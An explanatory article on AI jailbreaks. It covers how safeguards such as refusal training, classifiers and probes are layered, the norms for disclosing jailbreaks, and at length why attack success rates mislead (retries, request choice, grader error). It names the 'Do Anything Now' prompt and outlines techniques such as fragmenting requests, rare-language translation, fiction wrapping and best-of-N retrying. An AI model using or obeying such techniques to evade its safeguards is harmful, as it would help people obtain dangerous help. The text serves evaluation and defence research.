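# Measuring jailbreak robustness and disclosing jailbreaks

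## What is a jailbreak, and what does fixing one involve?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it does what its safeguards exist to prevent. The models are large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions in ordinary language and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. They learn things from their training text that would help someone make a weapon or break into a network. A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop that kind of misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse afterwards, or closing accounts.

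Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of requests to decline and requests to answer, adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until its replies are mostly right. The model learns a boundary between the two kinds of request rather than following a rule written in code. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, this boundary is an approximation, and although better data make it more accurate, no model generalises perfectly to requests unlike the ones it trained on. A jailbreak exploits the remaining errors, typically by wrapping a forbidden request in extra text so that the model treats the whole as something it may answer. This was very easy with early chatbots. One text from around the time of ChatGPT's launch, called "Do Anything Now",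 worked on almost any restricted subject, from cyberattacks to chemical weapons to sexual content.

Developers define "jailbreak" differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, defines jailbreaks as prompts "designed to circumvent model refusal training and elicit harmful assistance", and OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests with the other production safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term for any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, of any kind. A prompt can therefore be a jailbreak in OpenAI's sense and still get the attacker nothing, because a later filter blocks the answer. The wider sense is the useful one for anyone who wants to know what an attacker can obtain.

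### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a particular domain, which in the paper is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A narrow jailbreak works for only one request or a few. CNAS also applies the word "universal" to a text that works even across unrelated domains, as "Do Anything Now" did, so two people who report a universal jailbreak may have found jailbreaks that differ in breadth.

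A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI's working hypothesis about biological and chemical weapons is that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help, which makes a single leaked answer less worrying than a method that keeps producing them. Someone with a narrow jailbreak has to search for another one at the next step. This reasoning is weaker in cybersecurity, where one answer can be enough to do damage if it reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software. OpenAI tracks narrow failures there when they enable a consequential step.

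Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. The company sets its filters to block some requests that it expects to be harmless, as a safety margin around the harmful ones. A minor jailbreak gets past the filters only for requests in that margin.

A model may also give worse answers to a successful jailbreak than it would give an honest user. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of disguise on Claude Opus 4 with a graduate-level science test. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without any disguise, 49% under one method, and 32.3% under the other. The difference between the two methods worried them more than the drop in accuracy, because it suggests that attackers can look for methods that reduce accuracy less.

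### One request, layer by layer

When someone sends a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's servers) a disguised request for help attacking a computer network, one obstacle is the model's training to refuse. OpenAI strengthens this training by including attacks, many of which it has other AI models generate. It has also trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. The model may therefore answer a request from one account and refuse the same request from another.

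Classifiers are smaller AI systems that read a model's incoming requests or its answers and block those they score as dangerous. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and attackers exploited the separation. Some scattered a harmful request among innocent-looking pieces. Others got the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who had not read the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. They then compared the two systems by red-teaming, in which people attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The attackers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks of the older system in 695,000 queries and 2 of the newer one in 226,000, a rate about half as high. Two jailbreaks are few to base a comparison on, and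 the systems guarded different Claude models, but a lower rate is what we would expect from scoring requests and answers together.

The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run than the pair, and this is why current systems work in stages. As a model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). A linear probe is a very cheap classifier that takes these numbers as its input. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability of harm:

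p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the score over a run of neighbouring tokens so that a single outlier does not cause a whole conversation to be flagged. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

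Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes how the system handles cybersecurity requests. A probe screens all traffic and passes on whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A larger classifier, itself a language model, then scores the exchange, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. Because a flag from the probe only leads to a closer look, Anthropic can make the probe oversensitive. If the system blocks the request, on most interfaces a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-6 Astra. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output to the user while a separate check runs.

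Requests that get past these safeguards still leave a record, which slower safeguards can use. A patient attacker can divide a job into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions or accounts, so OpenAI also looks for patterns afterwards and bans users. OpenAI describes the combined aim of "refusals, blocks, and bans" as creating friction, a modest description that is probably accurate. Anthropic likewise concedes that each of its mechanisms is imperfect and relies on them working together, which security engineers call defence in depth.

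Most of these layers are separate from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presents two products that use the same model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos.

### What developers do when they fix one

The crudest fix is to block the exact text someone reported. This is quick, but rewording the text may be enough to get around the block, so developers generally target the underlying technique.

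Anthropic's Fable 5 model went offline in June 2026 because of a dispute over a reported jailbreak. In under three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, a tradeoff Anthropic acknowledged.

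A developer can also change what a classifier blocks. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later narrowed the block. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate permitted from blocked content, and took comments from outside experts. They used the new rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful material and research with both good and bad uses. The work took several weeks and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. A developer would follow the same steps to make a classifier block more.

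The slowest option is to retrain the model. OpenAI includes attacks in each new model's training. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that it then runs regression tests, in which it retries jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they still fail. Testing old attacks reveals little about how the model will handle new ones, so OpenAI took half of its fixed set of test prompts from an attacking model that had contributed nothing to the training.

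### How this differs from a software patch

People in the field speak of "patching" a jailbreak, which misleadingly suggests a fix like those made to ordinary software. A flaw in ordinary software comes from a programmer's mistake at an identifiable place, such as forgetting to check the length of an input. Correcting the line closes that route to every input, including ones nobody has thought of, and users who never sent a malformed input notice no change.

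Retraining a model to block a jailbreak slightly changes a great many parameters, rather than correcting one faulty line of code. Nobody can tell from these changes which other prompts now fail and which still work. Variants of the blocked prompt may still work, and making the model refuse broadly enough to stop them also makes it refuse harmless requests. CNAS observes that defenders facing the stronger attacks of 2026 have often had to overcorrect in this way.

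Better engineering can reduce the trade-off. Anthropic's first classifiers of this type refused 0.38% of production traffic, while their successors flag 0.05%. Anthropic also reports that the extra computation the classifiers need fell from 23.7% to roughly 1%. But the developer still has to choose a balance, and for Fable 5.1 Anthropic chose a wide safety margin because the model had become more capable.

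A hosted model is in one respect much easier to repair than most software, because the company that hosts it can change it for all users at once and nobody has to install anything. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), the manual of CERT/CC, a long-established American clearing house for reports of software flaws, contrasts online services with installed programs. Online services can often deploy a fix to most customers quickly, while owners of installed programs have to apply the update themselves and often lag. Some household devices need physical replacement.

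Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, don't have this advantage. They can release a better version but cannot recall or alter the copies already out. The outer layers don't help either, because whoever runs a copy can leave out the classifiers and has no account to ban. The only safeguard built into the copy is the model's training to refuse, and its owner can remove that with further training.

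How long a fix takes is disputed. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Both work in AI safety and have reported jailbreaks to developers, and they point to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 classifier is evidence for their view, at least for a single technique. But Anthropic itself allows that some jailbreaks may exploit a fundamental capability of the model and take a long time to patch, and only a redesign closed the gap between its input and output classifiers. Stopping a known technique can take just weeks, but removing the weakness that made it possible may not be feasible.

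### The vocabulary of disclosure

Someone who finds a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell, and when. The terms for these choices come from software security, where people have argued about the same choices for decades. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet. In response, the US Defense Department's research agency funded a team to coordinate how such emergencies were handled. That team became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has received reports of flaws and passed them to the companies responsible ever since.

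People had long traded knowledge of flaws in secret, and in 1993 a public mailing list named Bugtraq opened as an alternative. A remark in *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, attributes the list to dissatisfaction with CERT. Bugtraq became the home of full disclosure, the practice of publishing the details of a flaw at once, without waiting for a fix. Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a movement that fiercely opposed this and wanted all publication of previously unknown flaws to stop, because unskilled attackers copied what they read on the list. Economists later also asked whether publication helps defenders more than attackers.

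CERT/CC (2000) decided that from October of that year it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for circumstances such as active attacks. Most of the industry came to use coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Many people call this responsible disclosure, but CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes the two terms. In responsible disclosure the finder alone controls the timetable, while in coordinated disclosure both sides negotiate it. The period of silence is called an embargo, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it customarily lasts a few months. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, sometimes on condition that the finder signs a confidentiality agreement.

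The embargo is the first part of this that is hard to apply to jailbreaks, because it assumes a day on which the flaw is fixed. If a classifier stops one technique 99 times in 100, it is unclear whether the flaw has been fixed, and in an open-weight model it never is. Publishing too early also does lasting harm, since anyone who uses the jailbreak to collect dangerous information before the fix will still have it afterward.

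Coordination also assumes that a vendor can make the repair. That assumption failed in a case CERT/CC handled before chatbots were common, when it issued a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, are vulnerable to inputs designed to cause errors. The inventors of the method could not repair other people's products, and outsiders often could not tell which products used it. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models raises the same problem on a smaller scale, although the finder at least knows which companies to contact.

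Finally, what counts as a flaw depends on the developer's policy, which can change. Fable 5's filters blocked a large share of requests to look for software vulnerabilities, including many that were probably defensive. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities and keeps the block only for compiled programs. In June, a prompt that got Fable 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities counted as a jailbreak, but three months later users could make that request directly.

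## What does an attack success rate tell you?

Researchers usually measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests in a test that the model gives an answer graded as harmful when the attack is used. If a test contains 200 requests and 30 of the answers are graded as harmful, the rate is 15%. People use this rate to rank attacks by strength and models by safety.

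Despite its name, the rate doesn't count attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper from Microsoft, point out that it counts goals, meaning the things an attacker wants from the model. An attacker may try many times for each goal, and many papers count the goal as reached if any try works:

rate = (requests with at least one success in k tries) / (all requests in the test)

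Some figures look like attack success rates but have a different denominator. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic reported 2 high-risk jailbreaks in 226,000 queries. Each query was one attempt, so that figure can't be compared with a rate per request.

Every attack success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets, which requests are tested, and which grader decides what counts as a success. The grader is usually software but occasionally a person.

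### How many tries?

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that meets a refusal on one try may get an answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

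1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% for a single try to 39% for 50 tries, 60% for 90 and 98% for 392, even though the attack itself doesn't improve.

The number 392 comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak that varies the model's sampling settings, and reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an older method that optimises a string of added text. For each request, they drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. The older method's rate was based on one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The new jailbreak may well be better, but this comparison can't establish that.

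They then ran their own test on Llama 2, an open-weight chat model from Meta, sending each of 100 harmful requests 49 times under every setting. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any given try, but it raised others from practically no chance to a small one, which becomes a large chance over 49 tries.

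Two models with the same attack success rate on one try can have very different rates after many tries. Suppose both score 10% on one try. In the first model, each try at any request has an independent 10% chance of success, so after 50 tries per request the rate is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. In the second, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the rate after 50 tries is still 10%. Testing each request only once doesn't reveal how much more an attacker could get from the first model by retrying.

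The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's statement that its new classifier blocks the technique reported against Fable 5 in more than 99% of cases. If the remaining cases are a matter of luck on each try, retrying will eventually work. If they are a fixed set of unusual prompts, retrying any other prompt achieves nothing. (An attacker on a hosted service may also lose the account long before the 392nd try.)

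Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own probability of success and assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From this they derive how the share of unbroken requests shrinks between a small number of tries n and a large number N:

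1 − rate(N) ≈ (1 − rate(n)) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α describes how many requests have a near-zero chance of being broken on a single try. When many do, α is small and extra tries reduce the unbroken share slowly. With α at 0.5, for instance, ten times as many tries cut that share to about a third of its previous value.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, using three attacks, two models and two graders. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious alternative, putting each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, had an average error of 12.04 points because it treats a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed. A request with a 1-in-500 chance of success per try will usually fail 100 times in a row, but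 it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

Some attacks also gain more than others from extra tries, so which attack looks stronger can depend on the number of tries. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks under equal budgets. It counted every answer from the target model, including refusals and warm-up attempts, and stopped at the first success or after 100 answers. On a small Llama model, a method in which a second AI model searches for working prompts succeeded 60.5% of the time within 5 answers, compared with 43.5% for a method that only retries random variations. Within 100 answers, the random method was ahead, with 96.0% against 91.5%. Across five models, the random method averaged 81.3%, better than six of the seven AI-driven methods.

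He and colleagues set an attack's budget by the number of answers it gets from the target model, because anyone can count answers and because hosted services limit and ban heavy users. Attacks that use the same number of answers can still take different amounts of effort, since some AI-driven attacks query a helper model many times before they send anything to the target. None of the AI-driven attacks tested kept both helper queries and target answers low.

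An even simpler check is to repeat the harmful request without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and gave each one to Llama 2 fifty times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one try succeeded. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for their best method against the same model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two teams used different graders, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the success of some sophisticated jailbreaks comes from retrying.

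Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, got a similar result at an ordinary temperature. They put 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2. By their strictest measure, none worked on a single try, but half worked at least once in 100 tries. An informal manual check of the answers put the 100-try figure at about 42%.

#### Does the success repeat?

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) treats the attack success rate as a random variable, meaning that it can change when the same test is repeated. The paper tests four attacks on five open-weight models, using two graders and five random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices). It proposes a stricter count, in which a jailbreak succeeds only if the grader returns a harmful verdict on all k tries. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability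 that all k succeed is p^k. With p at 90%, an attacker is practically certain to succeed at least once in ten tries, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten.

Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, in one case from 96% to 80%. The drop was mostly due to the graders, whose outputs also vary randomly. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the grader's temperature to zero, the drop disappeared. One attack's ten-out-of-ten rate was 32% at a temperature of 1 and 86% at zero.

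The conclusion that published rates are inflated is right where randomness in the grader produced the success, but it is too strong as a general claim. Someone who needs one dangerous answer, and can recognise it, doesn't care whether the prompt would work again. The stricter count, which requires repeated success, is better for judging whether a prompt will work reliably for everyone who copies it or through every step of a long project. It also can't catch a grader that is consistently wrong, because that grader will give the same wrong verdict ten times.

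Changing the seed moved most results by up to 20 percentage points and one by 50, but that part of the test used only ten requests, so each counted for ten points. Lowering the temperature doesn't guarantee repeatable results on a hosted model. Monteuuis and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 harmless questions ten times each at a temperature of zero, and the answers matched exactly only 58.5% of the time.

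Monteuuis and colleagues varied the noise in the test, and the order of the attacks stayed the same throughout their experiments. This doesn't contradict He and Feng, because the rankings in those two papers changed when the attacker got more tries.

### Which requests?

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attacker working under specified conditions succeeds on a request drawn from a specified population, by a specified standard of success. They borrow this approach from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or intelligence. They set out two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison between success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing the chance of success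 in one try with the chance of success in 392 tries fails this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures the probability it is supposed to measure.

A badly chosen set of requests breaks the validity condition. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, that were meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. When they sent each request once to various models without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% succeeded, depending on the model. In some categories the figure was above 80%. Either the models had hardly any safeguards or many of the requests weren't harmful.

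Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found the second explanation more convincing. One supposedly forbidden question is how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chu and colleagues had singled out political activities as the category where jailbreaks succeeded most often, at over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Several are only questions about whether the model is able to do something forbidden, and a model can say yes without doing it.

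Success rates are also hard to compare between categories because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. The adult content requests might be much easier to refuse than the hate speech requests, so a higher rate in one category is little evidence that the model is weaker there. The comparison would make sense if the requests came from real traffic, because the rates would then measure how often the model complies with each kind of request in actual use.

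With a small test set, the success rate also depends partly on chance. Monteuuis and colleagues calculate a Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for a proportion. For an attack that succeeds on 25 of 50 requests, the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 63%. An attack that succeeds on none of the 50 could still have a true rate of up to 7%. These intervals account only for chance in drawing requests from a larger population, so they don't correct for a poor selection of requests. Repeating each request more often doesn't make up for having few requests.

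Some researchers tune a jailbreak on the same requests they later test it on, which tends to raise the success rate, while others hold the test requests back. When an attack comes in several versions, the rate also depends on how researchers combine the results. Suppose someone has ten prompt templates, and each works on a different tenth of the requests. The rate is 100% if a request counts as broken when any template works, but 10% if the researcher reports the best single template. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using the name "Top-1" for both. Only the rate for the best single template shows whether any of the templates is a universal jailbreak, one that works on most requests in a domain.

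Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that when an attack has adjustable settings, the success rate for one setting is not wrong but is incomplete without the spread of rates across the other variants.

### Which grader?

The simplest grader is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help", and it counts any answer containing none of them as a successful attack. Other graders are classifiers trained on labelled answers, or general language models that follow written scoring instructions.

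Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and graded the results in all three ways. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data and translates the answer back. Its average success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% by a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. It ranked first of the eight by the first two methods and last by the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but only translated the request back into English.

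Neither kind of grader is consistently stricter than the other. An attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model, the reverse of the pattern for translation. Newer graders also differ. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, two of them gave rates about 30% apart for the same models.

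To find out which grader is right, someone has to read the answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 answers that three people had each labelled, taking the majority view as correct. Two numbers describe how a grader performs against such labels. Its sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. They determine the rate it will report:

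observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts the real successes that the grader catches, and the second counts its false alarms. A grader with low recall can make a vulnerable model look robust. If the true rate is 40% and the grader raises no false alarms, the measured rate is 26% with a recall of 0.65 but only 2.4% with a recall of 0.06.

Those two recall figures are roughly the best and worst that Gao measured among three small general-purpose language models. HarmBench's own classifier had much higher recall but flagged more harmless answers as harmful. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from Gao's other figures, and the last column applies the formula to them.

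| Grader | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Reported rate if the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 49% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% | 3% |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful. It can be high even when a grader misses nearly all the harmful ones, as with the smallest Qwen model, so a paper that reports only precision may hide a serious undercount.

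Gao tested only small language models, with one wording of the instructions and answers from one dataset. A larger model with better instructions would probably catch more. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several published graders with human labels, and the best agreed with people on 92.3% of answers in one dataset. A second dataset left out refusals, so more of its answers were ambiguous. On that dataset, one grader was 85.5% accurate, but its precision was only 64.7%, so more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

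#### Can the errors be corrected?

Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision. This takes out the false alarms but does nothing about missed successes. It also assumes that the new test has about the same share of harmful answers as the labelled set, where it was 45%. Suppose the true rate is only 5%. The HarmBench classifier would report about 20%, most of it false alarms, and multiplying by 0.835 would bring this down only to 17%. It is better to solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

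true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives the correct 5%. But it relies on the grader making errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones, and there is good evidence that graders often don't.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that attacks drew from four open-weight models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four widely used graders often did little better than guessing, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the model. In one comparison, the attack that seemed best draws up to 10,000 answers per request. It came last when Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's success rate for the grader's precision.

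The sample makes the graders look worse than they would in a complete test, because people labelled only the answers that another automated grader had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to grade. Still, the flagged answers make up the success rate, so errors on them matter most.

Grading errors can also make an attack success rate too low. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 answers, most of which were difficult for the automated grader. The person counted 494 successful attacks, while the automated grading counted 402, with a recall of 0.69. Readers therefore can't correct for grading errors by assuming that every published rate is too high.

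A grader distorts a comparison most when its error rates differ between the things being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. On one model, the grader flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones, so it reports a rate of 46%. On the other, it flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones, so it reports 60%. Using the same grader for both models therefore doesn't make the comparison fair, even if its overall accuracy is the same on each.

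They also found published results in which the choice of grader reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. Under a rule-based grader, one jailbreak succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT grader, the figures were 64% and 36%.

An imperfect grader can still support a sound comparison if its errors affect all the conditions being compared about equally. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) studied which features of an image help it get past a model's safeguards. A person relabelled 250 answers and agreed with the automated grader on 80% of them. Replacing the grader's verdicts with the person's shifted the estimated rates by at most about 7 points and changed none of the main rankings. This kind of check takes little effort and tests for the grader errors that would change the conclusion.

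Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, nine people labelled the same 40 answers. Their reliability score, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.88 on the final verdict of safe or unsafe, but only 0.54 on whether an answer legitimised harm and 0.63 on whether it enabled harm. So people can agree that an answer is unsafe while disagreeing about why. After this trial, a single person labelled the rest of the 859 answers.

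#### False alarms add up over tries

When an attack gets several tries per request, a false alarm from the grader on any try makes the whole request count as a success. The chance of a false success therefore grows with the number of tries, by the same formula as the chance of a real one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader with a 1% false-alarm rate, given 50 independent chances per request, would produce a success rate of 39.5% for an attack that never works.

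This helps explain why the attack with 10,000 answers per request fell so far in the corrected ranking. It also means a grader that looks excellent on single answers may be useless for a test with many tries. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request rather than stopping at the first. Having a person read the flagged answers would be better still, and would take little work for a test with 50 requests.

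### Answers that comply but are useless

A model can comply with a jailbreak and still produce nothing useful to the attacker. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to judge whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it wouldn't run. This criterion is reasonable for testing whether refusal training holds, but it gives a poor estimate of what an attacker gains.

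Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, brought this problem to wide attention. Many papers at the time claimed success rates near 100%, and Souly and colleagues found that existing graders greatly overstated how well the jailbreaks worked compared with human judgment. They built a set of requests that a model can satisfy only by giving specific harmful information, and a grader that scores how useful the answer is. It asks whether the model refused (r, which is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise), how specific the answer is (s, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is (c, also from 1 to 5):

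score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer that is completely vague and unconvincing. An answer rated 4 for both specificity and convincingness scores 0.75. Researchers who need a yes-or-no result pick a cut-off. Nguyen and colleagues, who applied this scale with a different language model, counted any score above 0.5 as a successful attack.

Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks which get past a model's refusal training tend to make the model less capable, and that this is one reason for the empty answers.

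Their score has a weakness of its own, because an answer can be specific, convincing and wrong. Checking whether instructions for a weapon are correct would take an expert and perhaps a laboratory. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) avoids this by using questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. The researchers first make a model refuse these questions, then jailbreak it and mark its answers. The tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost, counting only the cases where the jailbreak got an answer:

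jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy before

On the science test that Cunningham and colleagues gave to Claude Opus 4, the two disguises cut accuracy from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%, relative losses of about 34% and 56%. An attack that gets an answer to 90% of requests but loses 56% of the model's accuracy yields only about 40% of the correct answers that an unrestricted model would give. An attack with a 60% success rate and no loss of accuracy would be more useful to an attacker, even though it would rank far lower by success rate.

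It is uncertain how far this carries over to real misuse. Accuracy on school mathematics is a stand-in, and a jailbreak might damage long practical instructions more or less than short calculations. The loss also depends on who is asking, since someone who knows the field can discard wrong answers and try again, while a novice may not notice them.

### What a report has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Authors can't easily repair this later unless they logged their experiments in great detail. Nguyen and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Monteuuis and colleagues all propose things to report, and their proposals fit together well. A reader who wants to compare two rates needs to know at least the following:

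- what counted as a success (any answer without a refusal, a breach of a named policy, or useful help), and whether the rate counts requests or single answers
- how many answers the attack drew from the target for each request and when it stopped, ideally with the success rate at every number of tries up to the limit
- how often the same requests succeeded with no jailbreak, given the same number of tries
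- where the requests came from, how many there were, and whether the researchers tuned the attack on them
- the exact version and settings of the target model, and which other safeguards were running
- which grader they used, at what temperature, and its sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled answers from each model and each attack in the comparison
- how much the result changed when they repeated the whole test

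The unaltered requests are probably the easiest item here to include and among the most informative, because they separate the jailbreak's effect from the effect of retrying. Saving the result of every try is also worthwhile, because other researchers can then calculate the success rate for fewer tries or apply a better grader.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that if an attack uses a grader to guide its search, it may find answers that score well with that grader but aren't useful. A different grader should therefore do the final count. They acknowledge that for two of the attacks in their own study, they used the same grader to guide the search and count the successes.

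Much of the evidence against the success rate comes from small open-weight models with weak safeguards, several of them years old. The distortions may well be larger or smaller for a hosted model behind several layers of classifiers. The arithmetic of repeated tries and false alarms applies to any model, though repeated tries are harder to get on a hosted service.

Success rates are still useful for comparing a model before and after a change, if the developer uses the same requests, number of tries and grader both times. OpenAI makes this kind of comparison when it retries old jailbreaks on new models. Most of the problems above affect both rates equally in such a comparison. The main exception is a change that alters the style of the model's answers, because style can affect the grader. Gao found that adding harmless framing around unchanged harmful content could reverse more than half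 of a language-model grader's correct verdicts.

Once people have confirmed the successes, a high attack success rate shows the least an attacker could achieve. If an attack gets useful answers to 40% of a fair set of requests within 20 tries, an attacker with the same access can do at least that well on similar requests. A low rate doesn't show the most an attacker could achieve, because it covers only the attacks that testers tried. An adaptive attack, which is designed against the particular defence, may do much better.

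## Can testing show that a safeguard will hold against new attacks?

The easiest way to test a safeguard is static testing, which means running a fixed list of known jailbreaks against it and counting how many work. This shows whether old attacks still succeed, which matters because anyone can copy them. It shows much less about how well the safeguard will hold against attacks designed for it.

The attacks in a static test worked on some earlier model, so many of them fail on a newer one with or without the safeguard. Developers may also have trained the safeguard on the same public attacks or similar ones, in which case a good score may only mean that it recognises them. The larger problem is that a static test measures an average over attacks somebody else chose, while an attacker needs only one that works and can keep looking for it. If a filter stops 999 of 1,000 listed attacks, the measured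 attack success rate is 0.1%, but anyone who has the remaining attack can still get past the filter.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

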